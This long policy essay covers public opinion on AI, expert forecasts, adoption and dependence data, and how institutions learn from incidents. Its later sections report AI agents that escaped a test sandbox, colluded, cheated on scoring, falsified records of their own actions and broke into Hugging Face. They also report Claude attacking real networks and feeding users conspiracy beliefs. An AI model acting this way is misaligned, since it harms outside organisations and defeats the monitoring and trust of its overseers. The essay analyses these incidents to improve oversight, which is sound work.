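This concern appears to have driven few votes in November's midterm elections. A Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

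The same article reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races, while groups that spent heavily to support AI struggled to turn that money into victories. These accounts are compatible because a question about the single most important issue does not record what a voter ranks second, and an issue that sways few people can still decide a close race.

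The local votes probably overstate national opposition, because places where people already object to data centres are more likely to hold one. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities.

A data centre has a specific location and electricity costs, so its neighbours have something definite to vote against, whereas loss of control over AI offers voters nothing comparable. Another reason for AI's low priority is that people tend to vote on problems they expect to have themselves. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 49% of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 thought AI was very risky for society, but only 24% thought it was very risky for them personally.

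### Why AI had not divided the parties

If most voters want rules, it is odd that politicians said so little about AI for so long. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated this through an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They preregistered the experiment by recording their plan in advance.

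Participants read either no statement or a fictional politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI. One version of the statement promised growth and new jobs, another warned of job losses, and a third described both possibilities. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. People who started out hopeful about technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started out worried reacted more to the optimistic one, so the two groups moved closer together. A party looking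 for an issue to excite its supporters and divide them from its opponents had little reason to choose AI.

The petition result is weaker than it first appears. Almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% of participants did. Willingness to sign also fell after the optimistic and balanced statements, so the experiment doesn't show that a pessimistic campaign would put people off. It is also unclear how closely three paragraphs from an invented politician resemble months of real campaigning.

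Events have partly overtaken the study's premise. Democrats and Republicans now give noticeably different answers to some questions about AI, including two from YouGov (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026):

| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very risky for society (Eom and colleagues) | October 2025 | 49% | 47% |
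| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, in Roser) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

The partisan gap on speed grew from 5 points to 22 over the summer, but different pollsters worded the two questions differently, which may explain some of the growth. Answers about whether the government has done too little also partly reflect views of President Trump. Environmental worries may be dividing the parties as well. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that the share of Americans very concerned about AI's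 environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, with Democrats accounting for most of the increase.

Members of both parties still agree on several safety measures. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar shares in both parties. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet, since 39% of adults trust neither to handle AI well. Bipartisan legislation is therefore possible, but it could quickly become less likely if one party made AI safety its cause.

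### What experts disagree about

Experts are much more divided than the public on the largest question, how likely AI is to cause human extinction, though voters might reasonably wait for them to agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, asked AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) to estimate the chance of this happening by 2100. The median was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap between the groups.

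In a 2025 follow-up, the institute checked four of the forecasters' predictions about AI, including whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, although the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse despite having the best general record. Across all four predictions, they had given what actually happened an average chance of about 10%, compared with 25% among the specialists.

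The institute found no relationship between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, including the risk of extinction. This makes some sense, because a person who misjudges how quickly AI learns mathematics can still be right that people will keep it under control.

In another of the institute's projects, published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for evidence that could settle the dispute. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Of the events they identified that might happen by 2030, the most useful was an independent finding that AI could copy itself and gain resources, but even that would have closed only about 5% of the gap. When they considered a broader range of terrible outcomes over a thousand years, the medians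 were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was about timing, which matters a great deal in deciding how urgently to act.

Experts have changed their minds about the speed of AI progress more readily. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers collectively estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Even experts' answers depend on wording, though. In the same survey, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* was 2116, although the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time.

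People can also agree on policy without agreeing on forecasts. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, whose expectations are far more alarming. They still disagreed about the next decade, but they agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems yet, and that companies should be more transparent.

### Telling people what experts think

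Climate campaigners have tried to build public agreement by telling people how much scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Before reading anything, 72% underestimated the share of scientists who agree that people are changing the climate, on average by 12 percentage points against the true figure of 97%. Some then read a message giving that figure, while others read something unrelated.

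The message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, so a person who had read it would have a higher estimate than a person who hadn't about 63% of the time. The effect on worry was only 0.05 standard deviations, which puts the same comparison close to 50%. The message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

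The messages had the largest effect on people who started with larger misperceptions, including those on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. This is encouraging because it suggests that accurate information needn't make an issue more partisan. But the samples were unrepresentative, with 68% of participants holding a university degree.

A similar message about extinction from AI would be impossible, because experts have no consensus on it. Campaigners could instead tell people about narrower points of agreement, such as the lack of a reliable method for aligning advanced AI. If the climate results also hold for AI, people would learn the fact but mostly keep their views about policy.

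### International scientific assessments

Governments have set up two bodies that could help establish such points of agreement. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together about a hundred experts, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries. It summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks and describes where experts disagree, but makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk imposing unnecessary rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait for proof.

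The International AI Safety Report's main problem is keeping up with AI progress. OpenAI announced much better results on reasoning tests after the experts had finished writing the first edition, so Bengio had to add a note about them. The team published two shorter updates later in 2025, before the second edition in February 2026. The IPCC usually takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment, which would be too slow to be useful for AI.

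The United Nations has also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to report annually. An advisory body proposed it in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. This took seventeen months, compared with seven years for the panel on antimicrobial resistance. But the AI panel's remit excludes military AI, and it may have limited influence over frontier developers if the United States, where most of them are based, doesn't accept it.

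Neither body can make governments act, but both could more realistically give opposing sides the same facts to argue from, so that a government can't dismiss a dangerous test result just because a rival country or a campaigning group reported it first.

### Citizens' assemblies and AI tools

A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to learn about a subject before they express a view on it. This could help with AI, since more than half of Americans feel unable to judge who should assess a model's safety. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended loosening the country's strict abortion law, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them. Assemblies seem to help most when politicians commit in advance to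 a public vote on their conclusions.

AI might make this kind of deliberation cheaper. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Google DeepMind researchers had an AI system draft statements summarising what groups of British participants could agree on. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. It is unclear whether people would accept an AI mediator in discussions about AI.

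AI has also helped people make more accurate forecasts. In another 2024 experiment, people who used a chatbot designed to assist them were about a quarter more accurate than those using a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. A chatbot designed to give overconfident advice helped too, so the researchers couldn't attribute the improvement to good advice alone.

Fact-checking has proved harder. In a third study from that year, ChatGPT correctly identified most false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but each one could do more harm as people come to trust the models more.

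### AI as a persuader

The abilities that make AI a good mediator also make it a good advocate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers because the donors gave up money.

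Hidden persuasion looks much less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

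So far, few people seek such conversations. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information before the midterms. If a conversation moved each of them 21 points in the same direction, average opinion would shift by about 1.7 points. That could decide a close election, but the effects would largely cancel out if chatbots argued for opposite sides.

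Public opinion about AI may be easier to move than opinion about a familiar economic policy. Battiston and colleagues found that only 24% of respondents who were not shown a political statement knew that chatbots work by prediction. The companies that supply the most popular chatbots also have a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. Outside researchers could check for bias by regularly asking the leading models the same policy questions and publishing how their answers change.

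## Data on how AI spreads and how far people depend on it

How far chatbots can sway public opinion depends partly on how many people use them and how heavily those people rely on them. Use is much easier to measure than reliance. Surveys count the firms that have an AI system, but rarely measure whether those firms could still do the work without it.

### Why adoption figures disagree

Estimates of AI use at work in the United States range from about a sixth to more than half, mainly because surveys measure different things. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) gives a recent result. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals' use of generative AI for work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time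 at Work* (November 2026) reports how often employees use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports whether companies have seen any effect on their operating profit.

| What the survey counts | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | About 25% | Late 2026 |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work (Allen) | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% | July–September 2026 |
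| Employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | 16% | July–September 2026 |
| Companies that report any effect on profit (McKinsey) | 37% | 2026 |

Firm size explains part of the difference. If a town has nine shops of four people each and a factory of 64, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 64% of workers have an employer that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. Your AI Reference (2026) quotes later Census figures of 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% for firms with four or fewer. Employees may also use chatbots that the person filling in the Census form doesn't know about.

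The wording of the survey question also affects the recorded rate. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about any business function. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in December. The recorded rate doubled from about 9% in mid-2025 to 18% at the end of the year, but it is hard to say how much of the increase was new adoption. The rate then stayed between 17% and 20% until May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The later rise to about a quarter is easier to trust because the question was no longer changing.

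Firms have become better at predicting their own AI adoption, which could give governments about six months' notice of a surge. TechInformed describes a US government working paper on these predictions. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

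None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as one adopter whether one manager drafts emails with a chatbot or AI handles every insurance claim. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* cite an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, total labour productivity would rise by less than one percent. McKinsey's profit figure was no higher than in its previous survey, which also suggests that adoption is growing faster than AI's economic effects.

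### What developers can see

Developers can observe what people do with AI. The best-known public source of this data is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that classify samples of conversations with Claude. Anthropic's API lets firms build Claude into their own software. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API was automation, meaning that people handed over a task instead of working through it with Claude. On the Claude.ai website, the share was about 50%.

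By February 2026, people were working collaboratively with Claude in 53% of website conversations, up from 52% three months earlier, according to PPC Land. This rise doesn't show that people were delegating less, because Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition that coding was moving from the website to more automated work through the API. If a website has 50 automated and 50 collaborative conversations and ten of the automated ones move to the API, the collaborative share rises to 56% even though nobody has started working more collaboratively.

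For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations in Claude Code, its programming agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task. For example, the typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Among conversations that used the same model, Claude Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Delegation could therefore increase as agent products spread, even if the models stopped improving.

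Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. The people who delegated most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They could be right, but their optimism would also fit Kulveit and colleagues' projection, in which wages rise before they collapse. The sample is far from representative, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The index also misses everyone who uses another company's AI or none at all.

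### How quickly frontier capabilities reach open models

The length of Toner's adaptation buffer depends largely on how soon open models match the frontier. The usual way to measure this lag is to find the earliest closed model that performed as well as a new open one and compare their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the closed model's.

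For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on December 11, 2025. The gap was therefore 187 days, or about six months. Other tests of the same model give different answers, including two from the British government's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

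| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Its release date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index of public benchmarks (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 103 days |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 131 days |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 187 days |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 204 days |

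The longest gap is twice the shortest. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and this may explain part of the difference. Matching closed models also seems harder on long tasks. In one of AISI's simulations, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer such simulations.

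Measuring the gap only on the day an open model is released understates it, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the daily gap. It found an average of four months between January and May 2026, but counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled scores. Requiring the open model to score higher outright would make the gap six months.

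Epoch AI found that open models trailed the leading models by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025. The newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), puts the best open model 93 days behind on December 3 and the best American open model 177 days behind. The methods behind these estimates differ too much to show a trend, but general capabilities have probably been reaching open models within three to six months for several years.

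In cybersecurity, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and put the gap near the top of AISI's newer range. The gap may have narrowed, but the change is too small to be sure.

Open models can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. By these estimates, closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks 2.8 times as long. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment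 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

Open models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both solved every time, AISI's cost per task was $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. All these estimates start from public releases, so they leave out any time a developer spends using a stronger model privately.

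### Dependence in conversations with Claude

Cheap and capable models make it easier to rely on AI, but usage counts don't show whether people still think for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* looked for evidence on that question in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, defined three kinds of "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. They call it potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

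A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted moral judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

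In severe cases, people often kept asking Claude for confirmation or instructions. Claude told some users that they were the targets of a conspiracy, and wrote complete romantic messages for others. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it.

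The severe rates are uncertain because even rare rating mistakes could change them substantially. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The model rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe cases of distorted belief. If it wrongly gave that rating to 0.05% of conversations, about two thirds of the reported cases would be false alarms.

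The researchers analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. The increase also appeared within high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But it may reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average, so training AI on user approval could make the problem worse.

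The study examined each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who asks Claude one harmless question before every decision for a year. It also measured individual dependence, not people's influence over whole institutions.

### Hiring, public decisions and finance

Few figures show how many important decisions institutions leave to AI, and some of the best come from finance. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms used AI. Of their uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's AI agents. PPC Land reports that in early 2026 Anthropic singled out automated trading and market operations as a business use in which people were largely absent from individual exchanges with the AI.

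Government records usually count AI systems rather than the decisions made with them. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, but the total doesn't show how many people each system affected or how often an official overruled it. AI use in hiring is even harder to measure. New York City requires employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools, but researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audits. The other employers may have broken the rule, used no such tools, or decided that the rule didn't cover theirs.

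### Indicators of lost influence and concentration

The indicators below combine measures of dependence and concentration with Kulveit and colleagues' proposals to track labour's share of income and decisions made by AI. The thresholds are judgments, and no official body has adopted the set.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | What would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | National statistics offices | A fall of three percentage points in three years while output grows |
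| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Finance ministries | Three yearly falls in a row without a tax reform that explains them |
| Refusals of jobs, loans or benefits without human review | Regulators, from random samples of case files | The share doubles in two years |
| Critical services that rely on one developer's models | Financial, health and energy regulators | One developer supports more than a third of services in a sector |
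| Time needed to restore a service without AI | The same regulators, through yearly drills | Recovery takes longer two years running, or fails |
| Severe disempowerment potential in conversations | Independent auditors with access to several developers | The rate rises for a year among the same users and within the same topics |

Labour's share of income also changes with recessions and commodity prices, so statisticians should compare industries. If the share fell by four percentage points in industries that use AI heavily and by one point elsewhere, AI might explain about three points of the fall in the AI-heavy industries. This would only be an estimate, because the industries that adopt AI first may differ in other ways.

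Officials can sign off on AI recommendations without properly reviewing them. An official who approves 300 in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. Regulators could insert cases with known errors and count how many the official catches, which would be better evidence of careful review than a signature on every file.

Concentration is easy to miss because ten software suppliers may all rent the same model. Regulators need to ask which model a service runs on, as well as who sold it. Drills would then show whether the service could cope without that model. A hospital that uses AI to write every letter but can switch to typists in an hour is much less dependent on AI than one that uses it only to schedule operations but no longer has anyone who can schedule them without it.

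Regulators would need legal access to case files and supplier contracts to collect some of this data, but other collection could start sooner. The Census Bureau already surveys firms every two weeks, so it could ask them which AI developer they depend on most and how long they could operate without it.

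## Incident reports and what institutions learn from them

Usage data can show that a hospital depends on AI, but people need incident reports to learn what happens when the AI goes wrong. Someone has to detect a problem and report it to people who can act on it. An independent investigator then works out the causes, and other organisations with similar systems hear the findings and change how they work. If any of these steps fails, another organisation may repeat the mistake.

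The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) distinguishes failures to detect a danger from failures to act on one. In 1988, the Morris worm halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day, and no agency had been watching for anything like it. The incident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. By contrast, scientists had long agreed that it was too early to create genetically modified babies, but no binding rule stopped a Chinese scientist from doing so in 2018.

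### How aviation learns from mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. NASA took on the job because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally won't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days, though this protection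 doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can demand records and testimony, but it can't write rules or impose fines. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts but not lawyers, and American law keeps the board's conclusions about a crash's cause out of lawsuits for damages. The board sends its recommendations to the FAA, which can order repairs to every aircraft of the same type.

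Learning from accidents works in aviation partly because crashes are hard to hide and flight recorders usually survive them. Airlines also fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so a fault found in one may be present in the others, and a crash at one airline can scare passengers away from all of them. AI developers have fewer of these advantages. A chatbot's harmful answer leaves no physical evidence, and the developer may replace the model before an investigation is finished.

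Even aviation regulators sometimes fail to act on known risks. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA warned pilots about a fault in the flight controls. That December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths from the two crashes to 346.

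### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but many got around both restrictions and began working together to cheat on the test.

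*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They obtained some private data, but the attack didn't even help them cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to defeat a check that its scoring program didn't make.

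OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come from its account and from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a message board, but they advise that the test needn't stop |
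| July 5 | OpenAI begins a security response after agents disrupt an internal service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the breach to its own models |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one last version of the model still running |

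OpenAI took nine days to discover that its models had broken into Hugging Face, or 55 days counting from the first sighting in May. Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity when the two companies' teams made contact.

These missed warnings are relevant to whether OpenAI had normalised deviance, as NASA did before the Challenger accident. The decision to continue in June fits that pattern. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, which suggests information wasn't reaching the right people. Better communication would help with that, but normalised deviance calls for a rule about when a test has to stop.

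### What the August reports established

Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI. The company published its full account on August 26, which was 36 days after it admitted its involvement. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research published their findings the same day.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded some forms of cheating. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents adopted goals from one another, and some questioned an action but carried on because another agent told them to.

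Weak safeguards made this worse. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying what the agents had done.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised to isolate its test systems better and to reward models in training for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

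Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' behaviour, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They planned to spend two days at the company, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They accepted no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

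The evidence was also less reliable than a flight recorder. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, which agents had created while experimenting with ways to fool the scoring program. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but couldn't rule out subtler ones. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

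### The official inquiries

Governments responded with several overlapping investigations. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that on August 4, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. Nguyen and colleagues report that attorneys general in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida have also made their own inquiries.

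In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

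The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies.

These inquiries can examine management, which Wijk and colleagues could not. But their main purpose is to hold someone accountable, and a company that expects to be sued has good reason to say as little as possible. Aviation reduces this conflict by having one agency find causes and another enforce the rules.

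### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Nguyen and colleagues object to descriptions of the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned". People at OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some of the work and resumed testing after a serious warning. If investigators concentrate on why the models behaved strangely, they may give the company a defence. Nguyen and colleagues would examine managers' decisions first and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. OpenAI's own evidence partly supports this view, since the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in a later version of the test.

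Even with better management, the models' behaviour would still need to be explained. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how training and deployment produced the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical. A few other agents refused. If researchers could explain the difference, developers might be able to train models to refuse more often.

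In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude attacked real systems after being told it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. With this version, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was more likely to do real harm, but still attacked. Setting up the test correctly would have protected the victims without correcting that behaviour.

The two explanations are compatible because companies decide how to train their models. As with the fatal Uber crash, both are useful. If training rewards cheating, investigators should find out why the model learned to cheat and why nobody fixed the rewards.

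AI companies could protect employees who report mistakes, as aviation does, without gaining immunity themselves. The FAA protects pilots who report honest errors, but that doesn't excuse an airline for poor maintenance. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking up.

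### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the real internet.

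That search missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August after it began assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this turned up no further cases of similar severity. METR's request for data had exposed a gap in Anthropic's search before any outside investigator reached a conclusion.

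According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test deliberately, not through a configuration mistake. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

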